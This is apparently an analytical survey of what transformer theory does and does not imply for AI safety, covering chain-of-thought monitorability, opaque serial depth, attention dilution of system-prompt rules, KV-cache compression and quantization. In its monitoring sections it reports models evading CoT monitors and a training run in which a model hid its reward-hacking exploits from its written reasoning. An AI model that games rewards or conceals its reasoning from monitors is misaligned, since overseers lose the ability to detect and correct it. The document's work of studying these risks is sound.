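Majority asks whether at least half the bits in a string are 1. Star-free, AC0 and BAPO all predict that this is hard, because hard attention picks out individual positions and cannot add up votes from a whole string. Soft attention can do it easily. If a head gives every position the same weight, the average it computes is the fraction of 1s, and the next part of the layer only has to compare that fraction with one half. The small transformers learned Majority at every size, and some that had trained on at most 32 bits still got it right at 256. (A softmax transformer with a fixed number of bits must eventually fail as strings get longer, but 256 bits is evidently not long enough for that to matter.)

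The pretrained models, however, failed Majority at 128 bits. The three hard-attention theories correctly predicted this failure, but their explanation is implausible because much smaller networks with soft attention can learn the task.

Parity is the task of deciding whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. It was hard in every experiment, as Star-free, AC0, C-RASP and Sensitivity predict. The first three base their prediction on expressivity, since no network of the kind they describe can compute parity for strings of every length. That can't explain why the small transformers failed on 8-bit strings, because there are only 256 such strings and a modest lookup table would be enough. With the largest training set, each string came up about 2,000 times on average during training, yet accuracy on the training examples was between 49.7% and 59.1% in the five runs, little better than guessing.

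Sensitivity gives a more plausible reason. The average sensitivity of a function f on strings of n bits is

$$\mathrm{as}_n(f)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\#\{i: f(x)\neq f(x^{\oplus i})\}\big]$$

where x is a random string and x^{⊕i} is the same string with bit i flipped. For parity, every flip changes the answer, so the average sensitivity is n. For Majority, a flip matters only when the vote is nearly tied, and the average sensitivity at 256 bits is only about 13. Hahn and Rofin proved that if a transformer computes a highly sensitive function, small changes to its weights also change its output a lot. The good settings are then narrow, isolated spots in the space of weights, which makes them hard for an optimizer to find.

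This theory sometimes fails too. It predicts that a transformer can learn to look up two or three bits and report their parity, because only a few bits matter. The small transformers didn't learn this, although they did learn the parity of two or three bits whose positions never changed.

For retrieval, C-RASP is the theory that gives the wrong prediction. A short C-RASP program can compute majority by counting the 1s and 0s and comparing the totals. Looking up the symbol at a requested position, such as 57, is harder because a count can't depend on which position is requested, so the program needs a separate line for each one. Soft attention avoids this problem because the query can match the key of the right position directly. Altabaa and colleagues proved that the gap is exponential for a family of lookup tasks with a parameter m. A C-RASP program for these tasks needs a size of at least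 order 2^m/m, while a single softmax head needs a width of order m. For m = 20, that is roughly 50,000 compared with 20, ignoring constant factors.

C-RASP therefore predicts that it is hard to look up a symbol by position, or to find the last earlier occurrence of the current symbol and report what came after it. But the small transformers learned to do both. The second task matters because researchers have found attention circuits, called induction heads, that do it in language models of many sizes. C-RASP correctly predicts that chains of two or three such lookups are hard, but transformers can represent these chains, so the obstacle again seems to be training.

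### Did the network learn the rule?

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, try to predict when a network trained on short inputs has learned a rule that also works on long ones. They imagine a learner that considers transformers with a context window of n tokens and keeps those that match the target rule exactly on every input of up to n/2 tokens. From these, it picks one that is nearly as simple as possible, by a measure that penalises large weights, many layers and attention between distant positions. They prove that for a certain class of rules, the chosen transformer is also right on every input of up to n tokens, once n is large enough. This class includes every rule that a suitable version of C-RASP can express.

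This may be why C-RASP did best in the second experiment, with 13 of 16 predictions right. But the imagined learner is very different from real training. It fits every short input perfectly, and its network can be as wide as necessary. Ordinary training also doesn't use that measure of simplicity, though Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting weights have a similar effect. The theorem also doesn't specify how large n has to be.

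The experiments show that a transformer can fail to learn a rule it is able to represent. All the theories that apply predict that tracking brackets nested up to four deep is easy. The small transformers managed it at every size when they were trained and tested at the same size. But when they were trained on at most 32 pairs of brackets, none of the 27 configurations was still right at 256 pairs, so none had learned the general rule.

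The opposite can also happen. With one type of bracket and no limit on depth, the standard configuration failed at the larger sizes in the first experiment. In the second, one of the 135 runs across all configurations succeeded up to 256 pairs. That run used no position encoding, only a marker at the start of the text. Someone who had tried only the standard configuration might have concluded that small transformers can't learn the task.

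### From simple tasks to safety

These results show which inferences from theory to safety are unreliable, but they don't measure how well models follow safety rules, because none of the 19 tasks is a safety task.

Suppose a model should share a record only if a list in its instructions links the user to that record. A proof that transformers can look up links in a list doesn't show that this model does so. In Altabaa and colleagues' first experiment, small transformers failed to learn such a lookup when the only feedback was on the final answer. They learned it at nearly every size when the researchers put the question before the list and also gave feedback on each link. A developer therefore has to test the trained model, including on inputs as long as those it will receive in use.

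A proof that a model cannot do something applies only to the computing budget it assumes, which here is a single pass with no notes or tools. When Altabaa and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same prompts but let it reason before answering, it solved all the tasks up to size 128 except bracket tracking, binary addition and one of the lookup tasks. Some of these failures may be artefacts of the test. The bracket task required a list of the legal next symbols after every bracket, and between 3% and 25% of the addition answers ran out of space, though excluding those would not have changed any grade. A system that can also run code can compute parity with a one-line program.

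Researchers can mistake a failure of training for a limit on what a model can compute. For example, *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) states that transformers of fixed depth cannot compute multi-digit addition, because their power is limited to TC0 or below. But even circuits in AC0, a weaker class than TC0, can add, so neither limit rules addition out. In the experiments of Altabaa and colleagues, accuracy on addition varied widely between runs and improved with more data, which suggests that the difficulty lies in learning. A better training method can remove that kind of difficulty, so a safety case should not treat it as permanent.

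### Does hard thinking have to be written down?

One prominent safety argument does rest on an upper bound. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers monitor the reasoning their models write for signs of an intent to misbehave, though it calls this method imperfect and possibly fragile. Part of the case for it is that a transformer must write down its reasoning on sufficiently hard tasks. Within one pass, information only moves upward through a fixed number of layers, and a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only if the model writes a token and then reads it. If a harmful plan needs a long series of dependent steps, some of those steps must therefore appear in text that people can read.

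Researchers at Google DeepMind made this precise. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of operations that a model can carry out without passing through something people can interpret, such as a written token. To measure it, they break the network down into operations with at most two inputs. Adding 1,024 numbers, for instance, takes 10 steps, because the additions can happen in pairs at the same time. If a transformer has L layers, T tokens of text and D numbers per token, its opaque serial depth is at most

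$$O\big(L(\log T+\log D)\big)$$

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a bound of 11,322 + 20 log₂ T steps for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, where T is the length of the text. At the model's maximum context length, the bound is 11,662 steps. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps.

Unlike the failures of small transformers on parity, this limit holds no matter how the model is trained. Gemma 3 27B cannot carry out more than 11,662 dependent steps of this kind between one token and the next. But this supports the safety argument only if the harmful task needs more steps than that, and nobody knows how many steps it takes to plan a data theft or decide to deceive a user. Complexity theorists widely believe that certain planning problems have no circuits of logarithmic depth, but this is unproved. It also concerns how the required depth grows with problem size, so it doesn't give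 a number to compare with 11,662.

The bound is also loose. Finding the shallowest circuit for a network is usually infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the depth of one particular circuit. Their automatic tool, which takes seconds instead of hours, gives results about 28% higher. A loose upper bound is still valid, but it doesn't rule out as many tasks that the model might do without writing anything.

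Theorems that a single pass must fail at some task are no more practical. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) discusses one such theorem, which guarantees failure on a task that requires L dependent steps if

$$H\,d\,p\le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where H is the number of attention heads, d is the width, p is the number of bits per number, and n is the length of the text. Take a tiny network with 32 heads, a width of 128 and 16-bit numbers. Even for L = 1, the theorem applies only to texts of at least 2^256 tokens, or about 10^77. The paper accordingly uses the theorem as a conceptual motivation and not as a prediction.

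### Hidden work within the bound

A model can do extra work while writing tokens that carry no information, such as a row of dots. Altabaa and colleagues cite a proof by London and Kanade that such pause tokens strictly increase what a transformer of constant depth can compute. Each dot gives the network another position at which to calculate, so the model can do more parallel work without writing anything readable. The limit on serial depth still holds, because dots that are always the same can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. The safety argument therefore covers only tasks that need many steps in sequence.

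A better trained model can also do more within the same bound. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without written steps when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this correlation. This improvement could happen without any change to the architecture, and therefore to the upper bound. So if today's models need to write down their reasoning on a task, that may often be because they haven't learned to do without it, not because the theorem rules it out.

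### Changing the architecture

The bound applies to ordinary transformers, and other designs allow far longer chains of hidden steps. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its internal lists of numbers straight back into the first layer instead of choosing a token. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different measure, which for a standard transformer comes to roughly

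$$L\,(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17)$$

where d is now the number of values per token and S is the length of the text. A model with 60 layers, 4,096 values per token and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 4,900. With 1,000 steps of latent reasoning, the depth would be about 4.9 million. If a model can store its internal numbers in a lasting memory and later read them back, the size of the network and the length of the text no longer limit the depth at all.

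Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in writing and has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. They want developers to publish their models' depth, partly because the design determines it, so it can be known before training starts.

The question became practical in September 2026, when Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that part of Astra runs through the same layers repeatedly, which adds serial steps without adding text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of its current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models. According to the company's system card, as quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's written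 reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. It is unclear whether extra depth is the cause.

### Can people trust what the model writes?

A model that has to write something down doesn't have to write it in a way that people understand. Sheffield and colleagues count a written token as readable if the model originally learned to use it from human text, even if later training has turned the reasoning into gibberish. They chose this rule so that a model's opaque depth is known in advance, but it means that a model with low opaque depth can still have unreadable reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that a transformer could in principle hide a computation in ordinary-looking text so well that no monitor would detect it, and they expect that training a model specifically to do this would eventually work.

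There is some evidence that models are not good at this yet. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which models struggled to evade a monitor while doing tasks that they could do well only with written reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, found that models were poor at controlling what they write in their reasoning. However, OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase that control. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is similarly worrying. It draws on the institute's own tests of models before release and reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

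Training can also remove the warning signs from a model's text without removing the behaviour. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Google tested the effect of training pressure on the written reasoning itself, in a small run that was not part of any released model. Among the cases where the model exploited flaws in its scoring, the share it did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end, while signs of such exploits in its solutions became more common. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning its exploits about as often as before.

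## What does idealized attention hide about rules in a long context?

A company gives its customer-service assistant a system prompt with the rule "never share a customer's address". The conversation then grows to 100,000 tokens of chat, retrieved documents and tool output. The rule is still in the context, but the model has to pick it out from everything else each time it writes a token.

With hard attention, a rule that has the highest score gets a weight of 1, however long the text is and even if its score is only slightly higher than the others. With soft attention, every other token takes some of the weight, so the rule's share tends to shrink as the text gets longer.

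### The dilution formula

Treat the rule as a single token with score s, and suppose that each of the other n − 1 tokens has a score of s − g. Softmax then gives the rule a weight of

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+(n-1)\,e^{s-g}}=\frac{e^{g}}{e^{g}+n-1}$$

With a lead of g = 10, the weight is about 0.96 at 1,000 tokens, 0.18 at 100,000 and 0.02 at a million. To keep half the weight, the rule needs a lead of ln(n − 1), which is 6.9 at 1,000 tokens and 13.8 at a million. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves that the lead must grow logarithmically with n in the worst case. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if all scores stay between two fixed limits, every weight eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

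But the limits can be so wide that they hardly matter. Some models normalize their queries and keys. If each is a list of 128 numbers with a typical size of 1, scores can range from −11.3 to 11.3. The rule's score can then exceed the others by as much as 22.6, which would give the rule more than 99.9% of the weight even among a million tokens.

The formula also underestimates the rule's weight when some tokens trail the rule by more than g, because it assumes that they all trail by only g. If token j trails by g_j, the rule's weight is 1/(1 + Σ exp(−g_j)). One other token with the same score as the rule halves the rule's weight, while 100,000 tokens that trail by 20 reduce it by only 0.02%. The weight therefore depends mainly on how many tokens score close to the rule, which the length of the text indicates only roughly.

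### From one weight to the whole network

Hahn (2019) showed in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that, because of dilution, changing any token except the last in a text of n tokens changes the output by O(1/n), or at most some constant divided by n. Barcelo and colleagues summarize his assumptions as softmax attention, bounded position embeddings, and position-wise layers that are Lipschitz, meaning they magnify a difference between two inputs by at most a fixed factor. Under these assumptions, swapping "never" for "always" in a rule would make less and less difference to the output as the conversation grows.

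The proof goes layer by layer. If all scores lie between −A and A, no weight can exceed e^(2A)/(n − 1), so the changed token barely affects the average at any other position. The next layer also picks up the change from those other positions, but each of them has changed only by something of order 1/n, and so has their average. After L layers with H heads each, the change at any other position is at most

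$$\frac{H^{L}\,C^{2L}\,D}{n},\qquad C=2\,(1+e^{2A}+\lambda)$$

where D is the size of the change in the embedding and λ is the factor by which the position-wise layers can magnify a difference.

The constant in this bound is enormous. The smallest model in *Ministral 3* (2026), a model family from Mistral, has 26 layers with 32 heads each. For a network of that shape, with A = 5 (which allows the lead of 10 used above) and λ = 1, the constant is about 10^280 times D. The model's context window is only 256,000 tokens, so the bound rules out nothing at any length that fits in it. Hahn cautions that the result, like the limit on parity, matters only for sufficiently long texts.

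If the program always picks the most probable token, even a tiny change in the output can matter, because any lead, however small, decides the choice unless rounding erases it.

### Ways around the lemma

Several designs avoid one of Hahn's assumptions or make his constant larger, and real models use most of them to some degree.

One way to keep the rule's weight from shrinking is to let the scores grow with the length of the text. If the network multiplies all scores by ln n, where n is the number of tokens, a lead of g becomes g ln n, and the rule's weight becomes n^g/(n^g + n − 1), which stays above one half whenever g is at least 1. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simplified model that log n is the right rate. In that model, slower growth makes all tokens collapse towards one direction, and faster growth stops attention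 from mixing information between tokens. But *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the right rate depends on how many competing tokens score close to the top.

Deployed models tend to use a weaker version. YaRN, a method for running a model on texts longer than its training texts, multiplies the scores by (1 + 0.1 ln s)², where s is the ratio of the new length to the old. For s = 4, this raises a lead of 10 to about 13, which in turn raises the weight at a million tokens from 0.02 to 0.30. Ministral 3 uses YaRN and also adjusts the scores by position. *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) describes YaRN's scaling for inputs beyond the training length.

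The benefit of scaling varies between models. In *SWAN-GPT* (2025), logarithmic scaling raised a retrieval score at 16,000 tokens from 0.005 to 0.907. In *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model did better on prompts of 512,000 tokens without YaRN's extra scaling.

Layer normalization, which nearly all real models have in some form, is another way around the lemma. It divides a list of numbers by its typical size, so if the whole list has shrunk like 1/n, normalization restores it, including the part that depends on the rule. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) uses this to build a transformer for parity whose error doesn't grow with length. This works only in the ideal case. Software adds a small constant ε to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the error grow with length again, though it stays lower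 than without normalization. In a language model, the list also holds a lot of information unrelated to the rule, which doesn't shrink, so normalization may restore very little.

Finally, real models have many heads and layers, which make Hahn's constant so large and allow some heads to specialize in finding instructions.

### Is it length or competition?

The lemma doesn't determine what happens at realistic lengths, so we need measurements. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked five small open models for the code. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens when the rest of the text was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. With g = 10, the simple formula predicts that the weight falls from 0.98 at 512 tokens to 0.40 at 32,768.

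When Liu filled the same space with sentences in the same format as the hidden one, accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21. Nearly all of the drop came from sentences that gave a different code for the same word. This test is a bit unfair, because if a text gives several codes for the river, the model can't tell from the question which one is correct. At 32,000 tokens, the text contained about 50 contradictory sentences on average. But Liu also measured how much attention the hidden sentence received, and this predicted errors far better than length did. Qwen2.5-1.5B rarely made errors until that attention had dropped to about 0.35, so a model can still use a sentence's content after its attention to the sentence has fallen considerably.

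For an operator, this suggests that 30,000 tokens of unrelated material may do less harm than a few sentences that look like instructions and contradict the rule. Hard attention would not solve that problem, since contradictory text that scored slightly higher than the rule would get all the weight. But the models had at most 3 billion parameters and only had to retrieve a number, whereas an assistant has to keep applying a rule.

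### Do models keep to a rule?

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in simulated 50-turn conversations, using rules that real users had given to chatbots, such as not to use any pronouns. When the user gave one rule in the first turn, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. With three rules at the start it fell by 38%, and with three rules added one after another it fell by 63%. The accuracy of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, fell by at most 12%, 25% and 40% in the same three settings.

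Part of this may simply be because the test program dropped the oldest part of any conversation that outgrew a model's context window, and that part could include the rule. But average accuracy still fell by 27% in a further test where every active rule was at most 15 turns old, and dropped rules can't explain that fall.

When the user replaced an old rule with a new one late in the conversation, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, though it then often declined faster than before. Models can evidently still follow a recent rule in a long context, so restating important rules from time to time may help. Repetition also increases a rule's weight in the formula, even though the formula ignores recency. With g = 10, a hundred copies of a rule in a million tokens have a combined weight of 0.69, compared with 0.02 for a single copy.

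In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had 12 models work through a simulated software failure. Each model read a policy file with eight formatting rules in the second turn, and between turns 5 and 25 it had to write a long report that tested all eight. The table shows how often four of the models followed five of these rules at turn 5 and at turn 25. Nearly every figure is based on 30 runs.

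| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| End with an audit mark | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% | 43% → 87% | 100% → 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 60% → 10% | 77% → 63% | 100% → 100% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
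| Never use the word "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |

Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay while requirements persist, and warns that security rules are mostly prohibitions. The data support a narrower claim, because results varied by rule and by model. The ban on bullet points failed badly in two of the four models, but the ban on "however" held in all four, and Qwen often left out the required audit mark. Nobody has yet tested whether a rule such as "never reveal a password" would behave like a rule about bullet points.

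Gamage attributes the failures to dilution, but length alone doesn't explain why the model stopped following one rule and kept following another, since all the rules were in the same file, at the same distance and in the same amount of text. Separately, Gamage added about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of cloud-computing tools, and several models failed more often. Filler of similar length but different content reproduced only 38% of this effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B, the only two models tested with this control.

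Imitation is a plausible alternative to dilution. Once a model has written one bulleted list, the list stays in the context as an example to copy, and the model copies the incident number in the same way. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### Do refusals weaken?

Refusing harmful requests is somewhat different, because post-training builds this behaviour into the weights, so it doesn't depend on a rule in the context. Even so, OpenAI warned in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later.

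Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave four models harmful tasks that required tools, followed by up to 200,000 tokens of random padding. There was no common trend:

- GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%.
- GPT-5's refusal rate was very high and did not fall.
- DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with moderate padding and more often near the limit of its context window.
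- Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80%, to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to its results section.

Fewer refusals did not mean that the models completed more harmful tasks. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer do even the harmless tasks, so it was probably failing to process the request. All four models are from 2025, and the test used only the easiest version of each task.

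In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) found that models playing fictional characters refused more often as the conversation grew. They used the system message to assign characters, such as a vampire, to seven models and continued the conversations for more than 100 rounds, or 60,000 to 110,000 tokens. At first, the models answered more unsafe requests in character than they did without one. As the character faded, the refusal rate rose towards its normal level. This suggests that a model falls back on its trained habits when its instructions lose influence. That is reassuring if the instructions made the model less safe, but not if an operator relies on them for a restriction that the model doesn't have by default.

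### Causes other than dilution

Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that training on mostly short texts may be the cause. One of Liu's experiments fits this idea. Liu hid the filler from the model's attention but left the position numbers unchanged, so that only distance could affect how the model used the sentence. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy dropped by 46 percentage points, although the same filler did no harm when visible. Liu's explanation is that the model's training never included such a large gap between positions.

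If training is the cause, better training should help. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that its models were "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts", meaning long stretches of autonomous work. Training its long-running model specifically to remember instructions kept the model aligned for longer. OpenAI gives no rates, but the improvement suggests that soft attention had not reached a hard limit at those lengths.

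A model can also find a rule in its context and still break it. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) tests whether a model still follows a rule when a user applies ordinary social pressure, and treats failures as a problem of applying the rule, not merely of finding it. More attention to the rule would not necessarily fix such failures.

### Sparse attention

Deployed models often don't use the attention that these theorems describe. Comparing every token with every earlier one takes time proportional to the square of the length, so many models use sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones. The simplest form is a sliding window, which covers only the most recent tokens. Olmo 3 7B, an open model, uses a sliding window in 24 of its 32 layers, according to *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026). In those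 layers, a rule outside the window gets an attention weight of exactly zero. Its content can reach the current token only through the eight layers with full attention, or in steps through the tokens in between.

Other designs choose which tokens to keep by their content. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes scoring whole documents first and then attending only to a shortlist. With g = 10, a method that always keeps 2,000 tokens gives the rule a weight of 0.92 at any context length if the rule is among them, and zero if it isn't. This selection is all-or-nothing, like hard attention. Hahn's lemma also no longer applies to the network, because a tiny change in a score can swap one selected token for another.

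Preventing dilution in this way doesn't guarantee that the model retrieves the relevant information. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) compared how concentrated attention stays as texts grow beyond the training length. With full attention, sharpening the scores substantially improved retrieval. A sparse design called NSA kept its attention concentrated without sharpening but still retrieved poorly.

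### Compressing the stored context

A model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with every token, and at a million tokens it takes up more memory than the weights in most models, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). Some systems therefore delete entries that seem unimportant. If they delete the entries for a rule, the model can no longer attend to it, even though the rule is still in the text of the conversation.

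In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested five deletion methods on two open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They compressed only the system prompt, which began with an order not to reveal the instructions and then gave the instructions. As they deleted more entries, the models kept following the instructions well but began to reveal them when a user simply asked. With the heaviest compression, leaks became rarer again because the models had lost the text they were supposed to keep secret.

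The methods had deleted far more of the secrecy rule than of the other instructions. When Chen and colleagues put the secrecy rule last, the assistant followed the other instructions less well instead. An operator who checks only whether the assistant still does its job could therefore miss that one of its restrictions has disappeared. Protecting selected words from deletion, or deleting evenly across all instructions, reduced the leaks with little harm to how well the assistant followed the other instructions.

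## What does exact arithmetic hide?

A computer rounds every number a model uses, but most proofs about transformers ignore this. An operator can also save memory without deleting parts of the stored context by using quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits. Rounding can change a theorem's conclusion, and sometimes whether a model refuses a request.

### From 32 bits to 4

Models commonly run in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is 1.0078. With so few digits, the order of addition can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the two small numbers are added first, their sum of 0.0043 is just large enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 and 1 are added first, the sum rounds back to 1, and it does so again after 0.0027 is added. In FP32, a 32-bit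 format, both orders give the same total.

A 4-bit copy of a model allows only sixteen values for each weight. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) mainly tests a format that gives each group of 64 weights its own scale, so the sixteen values fit that group's range. A 4-bit copy takes up about a quarter of the memory of the original, which is why people run them on phones and laptops.

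Theorists' conclusions depend on the numerical precision they assume. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the text's length, softmax transformers stay within TC0, the class of shallow circuits that can count. London and Kanade (2025) prove in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that with a fixed number of bits they stay within the weaker class AC0, so no such transformer can compute majority on texts of every length. For example, a running total eventually gets stuck. In BF16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1s one at a time never gets past 256. In FP32, the total gets stuck at 16,777,216.

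It is not entirely clear which of these two theorems better describes a real model. The logarithm of a 256,000-token context window is about 18 bits, which is more than the 8 significant bits of BF16 but less than the 24 of FP32. Hardware often keeps running totals in FP32, which is precise enough to count every token in the window exactly. The limit for fixed precision applies to deployed models, but it may take effect only on texts longer than their context windows.

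### Can two prompts produce the same internal state?

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that transformer language models almost surely have this property, where the input is a prompt and the output is the list of numbers at the last position after the final layer. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, smooth components, randomly drawn starting weights and finitely many steps of gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1.

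1. The network is real-analytic in its weights, which means that near any setting of the weights, a convergent power series gives its output exactly. Polynomials, exponentials and divisions by something other than zero are all analytic, and so are their combinations. A position-wise layer that replaces negative numbers with zero is not, because of the kink at zero, but current models mostly use smooth functions instead.
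2. Take two different prompts s and s′, and let r(s; θ) be the final list for prompt s with weights θ. The squared distance h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖² is analytic too, and the prompts collide exactly when it is zero.
3. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume. For example, a polynomial in two variables is zero along curves, which have no area. So it is enough to find one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If they end in different tokens, give those tokens different embeddings and switch off the rest of the network. If they differ earlier, make an attention head at the last position look almost entirely at the first difference and copy what it finds.
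4. A finite context window allows only finitely many pairs of prompts, and finitely many sets without volume still have no volume when combined. Random starting weights therefore avoid every collision with probability 1.
5. A training step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η is the step size. This could cause collisions only by flattening a region that has volume into one that has none. Such steps do exist. If the loss is θ²/2 and the step size is 1, a single step takes every starting weight to exactly 0. Nikolaou and colleagues show that with their step sizes, the determinant that measures how a step stretches volume is analytic and not zero everywhere. So it is zero only on a set without volume, and the weights still avoid every collision after any finite number of steps.

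The last step fails for real training because the weights in a computer lie on a finite grid, which has no volume (von Strauss, 2025, *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*).

The conclusion also fails, at least for long prompts. A list of 4,096 16-bit numbers can take at most about 10^19,728 values, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^20,000 prompts of 4,000 tokens, so some of those prompts must produce the same list. We can't tell from this count which prompts those are, or whether anyone will ever find two that do.

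### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and computer code, and compared the final lists for all roughly 5 billion pairs. No two lists came near the threshold of 10^−6 they had set for a collision. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance in the last layer was 0.62. They then took the ten prompts with the most similar lists, appended every possible token to each, and compared 343 billion more pairs without finding a collision.

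These searches cover a tiny share of possible prompts, all of them ordinary. They are good evidence that ordinary prompts don't collide, but weak evidence about prompts designed to collide.

The effect of quantization depends on which numbers are rounded. When Nikolaou and colleagues stored the weights in 8 or 4 bits, they again found no collisions, and the smallest distances grew. Von Strauss instead rounded the activations, which are the lists of numbers that pass through the network. In Llama 3 and Qwen models, rounding them to 8 bits caused no collisions, but rounding to 4 bits caused a few, mostly in the deeper layers.

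Von Strauss also proves a condition under which rounding is harmless. If the rounded values are δ apart, each of the d numbers in a list moves by at most δ/2, so the whole list moves by at most √d·δ/2. Two lists at a distance of m then cannot meet if

$$\delta<\frac{m}{\sqrt d}$$

For a smallest distance of 0.62 and lists of 4,096 numbers, the condition holds if δ is below about 0.0097. It is sufficient but not necessary, and applying it requires knowing the smallest distance over all the prompts that matter. An estimate from a sample may be too high.

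### Stored states can reveal the prompt

Injectivity implies that the internal state contains the whole prompt, but not that anyone can extract it. Nikolaou and colleagues built a method to extract it. The method needs the model's weights and one layer's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that the layer computed, one for each position in the prompt. The first list depends only on the first token, so the method tries tokens until one reproduces that list. It then uses the first token and the second list to find the second token in the same way, and so on. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a 20-token prompt takes at most 2 million attempts, although there are 10^100 possible prompts of that length.

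The method recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small, an early model, in an average of 28 seconds each. It also recovered 10-token prompts without error from 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so rounding the weights doesn't protect the user's text. Nobody yet has an efficient method that needs only the last list.

Hidden states could leak from a stored cache or from a service that splits a model across several companies' machines. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that anyone who stores or transmits hidden states is handling the user's text and should have the same legal duties as someone who handles the text itself. This seems right, and it doesn't depend on exact injectivity, because the method only has to tell apart the possible next tokens at each position. That is a much weaker requirement than having no collisions.

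### One prompt, several answers

Rounding can also make the same prompt produce different answers. A model set to temperature zero always picks the most probable token, so in exact arithmetic it would give the same text every time, but in practice the text often varies. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the way servers process many users' requests together in batches. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects how the hardware splits up long sums and therefore the order in which it adds and rounds the numbers.

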